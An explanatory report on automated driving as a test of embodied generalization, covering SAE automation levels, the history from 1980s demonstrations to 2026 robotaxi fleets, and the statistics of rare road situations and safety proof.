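# Rare road situations and automated driving as a test of physical generalization

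## What an automated car does and what generalization means here

In automated driving, hardware and software operate a road vehicle in place of a person. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set limits, which includes steering, accelerating, braking and monitoring the traffic around the car. Some of these systems now run driverless, meaning they operate on public roads with nobody in the vehicle responsible for driving. A driverless car that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi.

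Automated cars handle ordinary traffic well, but rare situations kept a person behind the wheel for decades and still cause most of the notable failures. The cars' record is relevant beyond transport because it bears on embodied generalization, the ability to act competently in physical situations that differ from those encountered in training.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose an automated car approaches a junction with a stop sign. Its cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver new data many times a second. Localization software works out where the car is, often by comparing the data with an HD map, a prebuilt centimetre-scale map of lanes, signs, signals and kerbs. Perception software uses the same data to identify objects such as the stop sign, a cyclist on the left and a parked van. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist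 could be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, such as braking to the line, waiting for the cyclist and pulling away, and a controller converts that plan into steering angle, brake pressure and throttle. The system repeats this process with newer data before the brakes take effect.

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineers' association SAE International. Its "dynamic driving task" has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or signals. The task excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel.

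In a modular design, each stage is a separate program that passes a defined output to the next. Engineers can write some stages by hand and train others. If the car runs a stop sign, they can check whether the sign was on the list of objects. The drawback is that errors in one stage carry over into later ones. If the planner receives "no sign", it can't correct the error because it doesn't have the camera image.

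An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. It need not reduce the scene to a list of object types chosen in advance, so a worker's posture or glance can in principle affect the plan. However, engineers have fewer places to look when something goes wrong. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning yields sophisticated behaviour with less up-front engineering, but that bad behaviour, once learned, can be arduous to train away. He labels this speculation. Many systems combine end-to-end and modular designs.

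### Levels, limits and the safe stop

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, while a person watches the road and corrects the software. That person counts as the driver even when their attention lapses, because the levels describe the role the design assigns, not what people actually do. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task but can request that a person take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system drives and handles its own failures without needing a person ready to take over, but only in a restricted set of conditions. Level 5 removes that restriction. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, at Level 4 and describes Level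 5 as very hard to achieve.

For anyone studying rare events, the gap between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most. When a Level 2 car meets something odd, the person in the seat can step in before anything happens, so an uneventful trip is weak evidence about the software. A driverless Level 4 car has no such filter on board. (It may have one at a distance, in the form of remote assistance: advice or approval from a person elsewhere while the car's software keeps driving.)

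*Driving Automation Definitions* applies the levels to features rather than vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The levels are not grades of skill. A shuttle that runs only on one military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph, can be Level 4, and so can a robotaxi that crosses a city at night. The two systems differ in their operational design domain, which is the roads, places, weather, speeds and other operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed each one.

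A human pilot or driver normally decides whether conditions are fit for the trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that without one, the car must by default enforce its own limits. It may have to refuse a trip. It also needs an acceptably safe response when events push it outside its domain at short notice, as when a storm arrives early.

That response usually ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car with a system failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. In other cases, the car may stop in its lane.

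Much of the confidence people place in driverless cars rests on this minimal-risk stop, because a car that cannot make sense of a scene can usually still stop. But a stationary car can cause harm in some places. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders in San Francisco, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. Not all of them were safety stops, and nobody definitively traced an injury to any of them, but a car that immobilizes itself in front of a fire engine shifts the risk onto other people. A successful stop is also poor evidence of generalization, because it requires little understanding of what lies ahead.

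### Edge cases and the long tail

In an example from Koopman, a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a stop sign fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is instead holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the pole to the side that reads "slow". Any good set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack the arrangement of them that changes what the car should do.

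In this report, an edge case is a situation that is missing from a system's training data or only thinly covered by it, whether or not people find it unusual. For example, pedestrians in winter coats are an edge case for a car whose engineers collected all their data in summer.

Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by an automated car, equipment defects aside, is an edge case by definition. This seems too strong, because it would make "edge cases cause the mistakes" true whatever happened on the road. One of the incidents in his own paper with Widen also counts against it. A US safety recall covered a driving automation system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Somebody chose that behaviour, so a shortage of examples didn't cause it. The claim that thin training data caused a given failure is therefore a hypothesis that needs evidence.

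The long tail consists of the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. It is long partly because the features of a street scene can combine in so many ways. A hundred ordinary features give 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Most of these combinations make no difference to how one should drive, but nobody has a list of the ones that do. Statisticians describe such cases with heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare kinds together keep a large share of the total probability, even far into the tail.

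### Skill and generalization

A car that handles the road worker correctly has shown skill, but whether it has generalized depends on the knowledge and training data its developers gave it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) centres his argument about how to evaluate AI on this distinction. He argues that developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, without necessarily improving its ability to handle situations it has not met. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new input to the nearest stored one and returns the stored response. Given unlimited examples, the table could master any video game while hardly generalizing at all.

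He also offers a measure of how much generalization a test demands. Let T be the shortest program that would have been perfect on the training situations, and S the shortest program that does well enough in the test. Write H(S) for the length of S, and H(S | T) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets T as input. Then

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S).

The value is 0 when the training program already suffices and approaches 1 when it hardly helps.

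In the stop sign example, if the training data held only signs on fixed posts, T amounts to "stop at the red octagon, go when clear", and S needs an extra clause about signs in people's hands. The length of that clause determines the difficulty. If the data also included road workers holding signs, T already contains the clause, and the difficulty is zero. The car behaves the same way in both cases. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real car, because shortest programs are not computable in general and companies rarely open their training data. But the formula shows that difficulty depends on the relation between test and training, which no video of the car can reveal.

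Chollet's full definition of intelligence builds on this. Roughly, it is skill at tasks of high generalization difficulty, divided by the prior knowledge and experience that the learner needed. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. This doubt does not affect the distinction between skill and generalization, which does not depend on Chollet's definition.

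Generalization comes in degrees, and for driving it helps to take them in steps.

The smallest step in generalization is to new samples of familiar situations, such as another fixed stop sign on another street at dusk. Chollet calls this local generalization, or robustness, which means handling new points from a known distribution given densely sampled examples from it. Even a situation that seems familiar can produce unpredictable behavior. In another of Koopman's examples, a model trained on dry and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp one as either.

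New combinations of familiar things, like the worker with the sign, are a larger step. Chollet's scale has no separate level for them. Handling such a combination counts as local generalization if engineers foresaw it and sampled it well. Otherwise, it begins to require what he calls broad generalization, or flexibility, which covers a wide category of tasks and environments, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen.

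Other situations are wholly new. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where road traffic must give way to crossing jet fighters. Some of what a driver knows from ordinary roads still applies there, since the driver has to stop, look and let the jet pass. Chollet's top level, extreme generalization, applies only to entirely new tasks that share just abstract features with earlier ones. A car never faces such tasks, because its task is always driving.

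Chollet gives a Level 5 self-driving car as an example of broad generalization. In 2019 he judged that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not achieved it. He thought deep learning worked like a lookup table and needed dense sampling of possible situations, which he considered impractical for Level 5. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by plain supervised learning.

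Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver, but they operate at Level 4, within a restricted domain that makes dense sampling more practical. Their success therefore doesn't settle whether Chollet was right. He also allowed that descendants of deep learning might generalize more strongly, but said this would have to be measured directly rather than inferred from high skill.

A driverless fleet may cope with a rare event, such as the encounter with the road worker, for several reasons. The software may have generalized, combining what it had learned about workers, poles and signs into a response that it had no example of. The training data may have already covered the situation, with thousands of workers with signs. Engineered support may also explain the result, such as a map that shows no permanent sign at that spot, a hand-written rule for roadworks, or a service area that leaves the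 street out. Or the car may have stopped until a remote assistant told it when to go.

These explanations can combine, and a bystander would see the same well-behaved car under any of them. Chollet distinguishes two senses of generalization. In the "system-centric" sense, a car generalizes if it handles a situation the system itself had not met before. The "developer-aware" sense counts only situations that were new to the developers too. A car that passes the road worker because an engineer anticipated the situation and wrote a rule for it generalizes only in the system-centric sense.

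### Why driving is a good test and a narrow one

Few learned systems have acted in the physical world for as long as automated cars have, among so many people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Their mistakes have serious consequences and leave records. In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports. International rules were adopted on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that they require manufacturers to monitor and report performance in service, to store safety-relevant data on board, and to match or exceed a competent human driver. Because crash reports record failures, a rare event that went well, or that went badly without hurting anyone, usually leaves no public record.

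Driving requires few kinds of physical action. Of the six parts of the driving task, only steering and speed control move the vehicle, so the software's analysis of a scene results only in a direction and a speed. Apart from its tyres on the road, the car is meant to touch nothing. Chollet's examples of broad generalization include the Level 5 car and a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. That robot would have to open cupboards, grip a mug of unknown weight and pour hot water, and most of those steps require contact with objects.

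## From road demonstrations to driverless taxis

A van drove itself along a German motorway in 1987, but the general public could not hail a driverless car until 2020. The early demonstrations were genuine, though the conditions of each drive and the tasks people still handled show how far they were from a taxi service.

### Long drives with someone at the wheel

The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, describes how his team at a Munich university fitted a five-tonne test van with computer vision. In 1987 the van drove itself at its top speed of 96 km/h on an empty stretch of new Autobahn. By 1994 the team and Daimler-Benz had two Mercedes saloons driving themselves in heavy three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h. The software could track ten other vehicles, though a safety driver still approved each overtaking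 manoeuvre.

In November 1995 one of these saloons, VaMP, drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a Dyna-Vision page on Dickmanns's work, the software controlled steering and speed for more than 1,600 km, usually at 80 to 130 km/h and at up to 180 km/h on a clear stretch. Its longest uninterrupted run was about 160 km. The car changed lanes more than 400 times, but the safety driver triggered every change because the software had no view to the rear. At top speed the safety driver also had to look out for distant obstacles. The cameras were black and white, a serious handicap at construction sites, where yellow lines run beside the usual white ones. The team listed six improvements for the next system and gave top priority to the ability to judge the quality of its own perception and decisions and to detect its own errors, which had been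 the safety driver's job in 1995.

The main American programme was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which built a series of vehicles called Navlab. One of its programs, ALVINN, was an early end-to-end driving model. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this network learned to drive the Navlab van in under five minutes by watching how a person responded to new situations. In recollections published in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), his colleague Todd Jochem writes that by late 1994 Pomerleau doubted that ALVINN could perform well across all road types, weather and lighting. Pomerleau scrapped it and wrote a new program, RALPH, in a few months.

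In July 1995, RALPH steered a minivan for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98.2%, by Jochem's figures. However, the two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes, so in today's terms the van had a Level 1 feature. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) says they had to take the wheel because of new asphalt without lane markings, low sun and shadows, all of which most human drivers would find unremarkable.

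Twenty years later, the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York. It drove itself for 99% of the 3,400-mile trip, according to Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. The people on board intervened once when traffic was weaving through a construction zone and once when the car would not move into a busy left lane. Two decades of work had raised the advertised share of self-driven miles by less than one percentage point, although the newer car handled far more of the driving tasks. The share of miles is a poor measure of progress because easy motorway miles far outnumber the difficult ones.

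### Races on closed courses

In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard. None of the 15 finalists finished. Eight failed to reach the one-mile mark, and The Washington Times (2004) lists stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation among the teams' troubles. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles before it misjudged a switchback by six inches and got stuck, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. Much of the trouble was mechanical and had little to do with generalization.

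Progress was then very fast. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014), or about 19 mph. The vehicles did not have to deal with moving traffic. When one caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one only had to drive round a stationary vehicle.

DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge, held in November 2007 on the streets of a closed air force base in California. It invited 35 of the 89 applicants to the qualifying round. Eleven reached the final and six finished. The 60-mile task included merging, busy junctions, overtaking, a U-turn and a detour round a blocked road, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). There were no pedestrians, and the teams knew in advance what kinds of manoeuvre to prepare for,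 so the race required limited generalization in Chollet's developer-aware sense.

### Google and the first empty driver's seats

Google hired several of the leading racers and began its own project in 2009. One of its first goals was to drive ten 100-mile routes on public roads, each without an intervention, which the team achieved in 2010. The team could retry a route after a failure, but a passenger service can't do this.

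In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, ten years after completing the ten routes without driver intervention.

Two accidents changed the industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber suspended its road tests and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless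 permits, and the company withdrew its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People set optimistic dates for automated driving before Google's project began and before the better-known forecasts. In the 1990s the US government backed highways that would guide cars, and its researchers demonstrated hands-free driving on 7.6 miles of closed road near San Diego. Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road* suggested that being asleep at the wheel might not be so bad by 2020. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the military missed that target by a wide margin.

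| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Phoenix families began riding in 2017 with a safety driver; the driverless service opened to the public in 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford gave up on the plan, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
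| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and withdrew in 2023 |
| January 2018 | The roboticist Rodney Brooks: no taxi service with free choice of pick-up point in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, with remote assistance |
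| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides began in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat |

Most of these dates were too early, and most came from companies with something to sell, so it is hard to know how many of the forecasters believed them. Brooks, who had no robotaxi to sell, predicted dates that were too late. Pomerleau's forecasts were fairly accurate. He recalls saying in 1995 that full autonomy was 10 to 20 years away, and in 2015 he expected commercially available vehicles in another five or ten. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in March 2016 that estimates of three years and of thirty were both partly right, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads, which is roughly what happened.

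Liu and Feng (2022) wrote in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available. Waymo had been running a driverless taxi service for almost two years by then, so the statement is true only if "commercially available" means that people can buy the car.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around 2014. It drove perfectly around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. By his rough recollection, Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

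Karpathy did not specify what the 90% measures. If we count by the mile, a car that fails on one mile in 10ⁿ has n nines of reliability. The last column below applies each failure rate to 270 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

| Miles without failure | Average miles between failures | Expected failures in 270 million miles |
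|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 27 million |
| 99% | 100 | 2.7 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 270,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 2,700 |
| 99.9999% | 1 million | 270 |
| 99.99999% | 10 million | 27 |
| 99.999999% | 100 million | about 3 |

One good ride is poor evidence that a driverless car is reliable. If failures are independent, a car with a 99% chance of driving each mile without a failure has an 82% chance of completing a 20-mile trip without one (0.99²⁰). For a car at 99.99% per mile, the chance is 99.8%. The first car fails a hundred times as often per mile, but a passenger could hardly tell the two apart from one perfect ride.

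The number of nines a real system has reached depends on what counts as a failure, and a company can have four by one definition and seven by another. VaMP averaged about 9 km between resets in 1995, short of the first nine. Liu and Feng report that test drivers or software ended automated driving in California about once per 50,000 miles in 2021. For human drivers, Patel gives a figure of one mistake every 400,000 miles, and Liu and Feng give one death per 100 million miles. These figures are not directly comparable, because most takeovers would never have led to a crash, let alone a death.

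The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and it may be too optimistic. Liu and Feng argue that the effort needed to handle dangerous events rises steeply as the events get rarer, because nearly all the data a fleet collects contains little information about them. If they are right, the later nines take more work than the early ones.

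### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It provides more than half a million rides a week, Sataua reports, and has about 4,000 cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that it wants 8,000 by the end of this year. Counts of its US service areas range from 13 to 15, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, lists ten countries abroad where it is preparing to launch. The fleet is concentrated in a few cities. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together have at least 2,600 of the cars, while Houston has about 50, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). As Waymo grows, its cars keep running into situations they aren't prepared to handle, The Star reports in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

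Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car in January 2026. By July, the company said, its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). That is about one seven-hundredth of Waymo's total. It is also slightly less than the distance Patel gives for a single human mistake, so an average person would have a fair chance of matching that record. Amazon's Zoox opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a vehicle without a steering wheel.

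In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis, and WeRide has expanded to Abu Dhabi. Driverless trucking is at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, but the software kept driving.

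### Why it took so long

Liu and Feng attribute the delay to the rarity of dangerous events in a highly varied environment, which makes it a problem of generalization. Roadworks fit this account well. They were a weak point for VaMP in 1995, they made Delphi's driver take over in 2015, and in November 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides after cars drove into a construction closure. The details differed each time, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the variety of roadworks rather than in one missing skill.

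Patel objected to treating this history as a guide to the future. He suggested that much of the time went into basic perception and common sense, which newer general-purpose models have from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of this they have. If Patel is right, the long delay was due more to the tools of the period than to any permanent difficulty in learning to act in the physical world.

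Another possible explanation for the gap between demonstration and product is the high safety standard for cars. Many products can go on sale even if they fail one time in a hundred, but a car cannot, and Karpathy cites how serious a failure can be as a main reason for the gap. Liu and Feng mention commentators who want automated cars to be between 2 and 100 times safer than human drivers. If the safety standard explains the gap, the cars may have generalized well enough for less dangerous work years ago. But Liu and Feng also judged in 2022 that the cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. If so, most of them would not have met even a human-level standard.

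Money mattered too. Dickmanns's partnership with Daimler-Benz ended in 1996, a year after the drive to Denmark, and Ford gave up in 2022 while its cars were still in testing. Karpathy thinks Waymo's fleet has stayed small because the service is not yet economical. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. A company in that position may leave a hard district unserved because serving it would be unprofitable, even if the software could handle it.

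Regulation is the weakest explanation for the delay in the early years, at least in Arizona. The state imposed few restrictions on Waymo, yet the company still took about three years to go from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to a service open to everyone. Regulators have had more influence in California, but their decisions are hard to separate from the other causes. The state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because the cars had mishandled roadworks and the regulator would not accept the risk. The company now has to pay to fix the problem while it loses the fares.

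## The statistics of rare road situations

How fast an automated car improves with experience depends on both how often it fails and how many kinds of situation cause the failures, so two cars with the same failure rate can improve at very different speeds.

### A billion test miles

Koopman (2018) gave an example in round numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In his example, two cars each run into an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

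The first car's surprises come from 100 kinds of situation, all equally common, so each kind turns up once per 100 million miles. The test produces about 1,000 surprises, ten of each kind. Engineers see every kind and may be able to fix them all.

The second car's surprises come from 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is of a different kind, so the engineers have met only 1% of the kinds. If they fix all of those perfectly, the other 99% still occur, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

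Koopman calls this the heavy tail testing ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that it could prevent a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from achieving acceptable safety.

In principle, the second car could eliminate most of its surprises with enough testing. If there are K equally common kinds, the share of surprises that comes from unseen kinds is about e^(−n/K) after n surprises. This share decays exponentially and has fallen substantially once n is comparable with K. The second car would need about 230 billion miles to eliminate 90% of its surprises, but only twice that to eliminate 99%. A true heavy tail is worse in the long run, because however many kinds testing uncovers, rarer ones remain.

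### When the kinds differ in frequency

A power law is a standard model of how often different kinds of road situations occur. The k-th most common kind has a rate proportional to k^−a. If a is 2, the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail.

After n surprises, engineers have probably met the kinds whose share of the total is well above 1/n and missed the ones well below it. The dividing line falls at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). All the kinds beyond rank m together have a share proportional to m^−(a−1). Putting the first expression into the second gives the result:

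unseen share ≈ constant × n^−(1−1/a).

Novikov (2026) proved this law and the exponential case in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, and found the constant. Hutter (2021) had derived the same law in *Learning Curve Theory* for a learner that memorizes every example and fails on anything new. The table applies Novikov's formula to Koopman's starting point of one surprise per million miles.

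| a | Unseen share after a billion miles | Miles between surprises once engineers fix every kind they saw | Total miles for a further tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 46 million | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 9% | 11 million | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.25 | 27% | 3.7 million | 100,000 times as many |
| 1.1 | 60% | 1.7 million | 100 billion times as many |

All four cars gain more from their first billion miles than Koopman's second car does, because testing catches the common kinds early. After that, the gains slow sharply. At a = 1.25, the next tenfold cut takes 100 trillion miles, or more than 30 years of all US driving.

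This bears on Karpathy's march of nines, since each nine is a tenfold cut in failures. Under a power law, each further nine multiplies the miles needed by the same factor, which is much less favorable than adding the same amount of work each time. Miles are not the same as work, though, because engineers can do more with a mile than wait for a failure.

Hutter also shows that a memorizing learner can't do much better than this when there are infinitely many kinds of situation. Even if their frequencies fall exponentially, the share of situations that are of unseen kinds falls only as 1/n, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times the miles.

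Novikov warns against concluding that a fleet's surprises are heavy-tailed because its failures fall slowly. A power-law curve also appears when a learner picks up different parts of a task at very different speeds, and in practice it is very hard to tell from the data which mechanism produced the curve.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Counting repeats is a more direct way to find out which of Koopman's cars one has. After a billion miles, the first car's log has about ten entries for each kind of situation. The second car's log has about 1,000 entries, of which roughly 990 are of a kind that appears only once.

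The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (events seen).

This is practically zero for the first car and 99% for the second. The formula comes from taking each event out of the log in turn and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had only the rest. An event would have been new exactly when its kind appears only once in the log.

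Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution. Their proof constructs pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the unseen share is 40% larger in one than in the other. Good-Turing does achieve a small percentage error for power-law tails, which are the case that worries Koopman. It fails to do so for tails that thin out very quickly, but there the unseen share is tiny anyway.

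A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, forecasts how many new kinds of situation will turn up in additional data. It performs well until the new data equal the old in size and can become unstable after that, according to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026). A company that has driven a billion miles could therefore forecast how many new kinds it will meet in its second billion, but probably not in the hundred billion that might matter.

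A harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind of situation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to the deployment of machine learning systems, makes this choice a key step, and counts situations with too few examples as well as those with none. Suppose a car has trouble at 50 roadworks. The estimate is 100% if every layout is its own kind, because all 50 are then new, but zero if "roadworks" is one kind. For engineering purposes, two situations should count as the same kind when learning to handle one also enables the car to handle the other, which depends on how its software generalizes.

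### Objects, combinations and shared events

Koopman's edge cases include several sorts of rarity, and the statistics treat them differently.

Rare objects, like the stop sign for crossing jets, fit a ranked list best. Each is a recognizable thing, and once engineers know about it, they can collect or make examples.

Rare combinations of ordinary things, like the road worker holding a stop sign or a pupil with one printed on a T-shirt, are far more numerous. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) counts whole scenes. With n independent yes-or-no features there are 2^n classes, so thirty features give over a billion. Even if only a tiny fraction of these call for special behaviour, the ranked list becomes very long.

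The formulas so far treat each surprise as an independent draw, so they also fail when one event affects many cars at once. Koopman's examples are a power outage, a hurricane and an earthquake. Suppose a fleet's 1,000 surprises came from two city-wide emergencies of different kinds, each affecting 500 cars. If we count each car separately, neither kind appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of something new is zero. The estimate rises to 100% if we count each emergency once, because both kinds then appear only once. Counting by emergency is the sensible choice, since the engineers have seen two emergencies and learned very little about a third.

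Shared events also matter because they can make many cars need help at once, which an average per mile doesn't show. A thousand cars that each need help once a month are easy to look after unless they all need it in the same ten minutes. Koopman asks companies to plan for such surges in demand for remote assistance.

All of this assumes that the distribution of road situations stays fixed. Koopman points out that the world keeps changing, so kinds of situations that testing didn't cover can replace ones it did.

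### What anyone has measured

The shape of the real distribution is largely an assumption. Koopman's slide on the subject is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and the question mark is his. His 100,000 kinds and the values of a in the table are illustrations.

The closest thing to a direct measurement concerns the motion of vehicles. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with the spread to expect around the prediction. They then looked at the leftover error, measured in units of that spread. Across recordings of human and automated driving from several continents, the chance that this error exceeds a size s fits a shifted power law,

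(1 + s/b)^(1/k),

where b is a positive scale and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is. A Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve, underestimated errors beyond five units by a factor of about 71,000 on average. The shifted power law came within about 12%. The difference carried over to simulated traffic. Vehicles with Gaussian errors had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the power law produced about 3.1 human-driver crashes per million miles, against a real rate of around 2.

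This is good evidence that extreme manoeuvres are far more common than a bell curve implies, but it does not measure how many kinds of situation there are. A hard brake for a child and a hard brake for a plastic bag can produce the same error, so nobody can use k from this study to find a. The tail is also less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In the fitted values, the chance of a large error falls roughly as s^−1.2 in one set of recordings and as s^−67 in another, and the second is so steep that it is hard to distinguish from exponential decay.

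Other researchers have tried to count situations. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) sorts more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways into ten categories and reports 100% coverage under certain conditions. This means the collection covers what its makers decided to look for, and they leave the completeness of the driving data to future work. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) goes further by using the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The same calculation can be reversed to find the frequency above which a dataset of a given size contains every category, with a stated confidence. This limits how common a missing category can be, but leaves open how many rarer categories there are, and those are the ones that matter in a heavy tail.

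### Proving that a car is safe enough

Counting only the harm avoids the question of kinds. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles this would take.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If miles are alike and independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F = 0.0000000109. To be 95% confident that a car is no worse, one needs a run of death-free miles so long that a car exactly as dangerous as the human average would manage it only 5% of the time:

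(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles the formula requires if there are no deaths. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles nearly equal that distance, but a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The formula also assumes one fixed car, while a real fleet's software and territory change over time.

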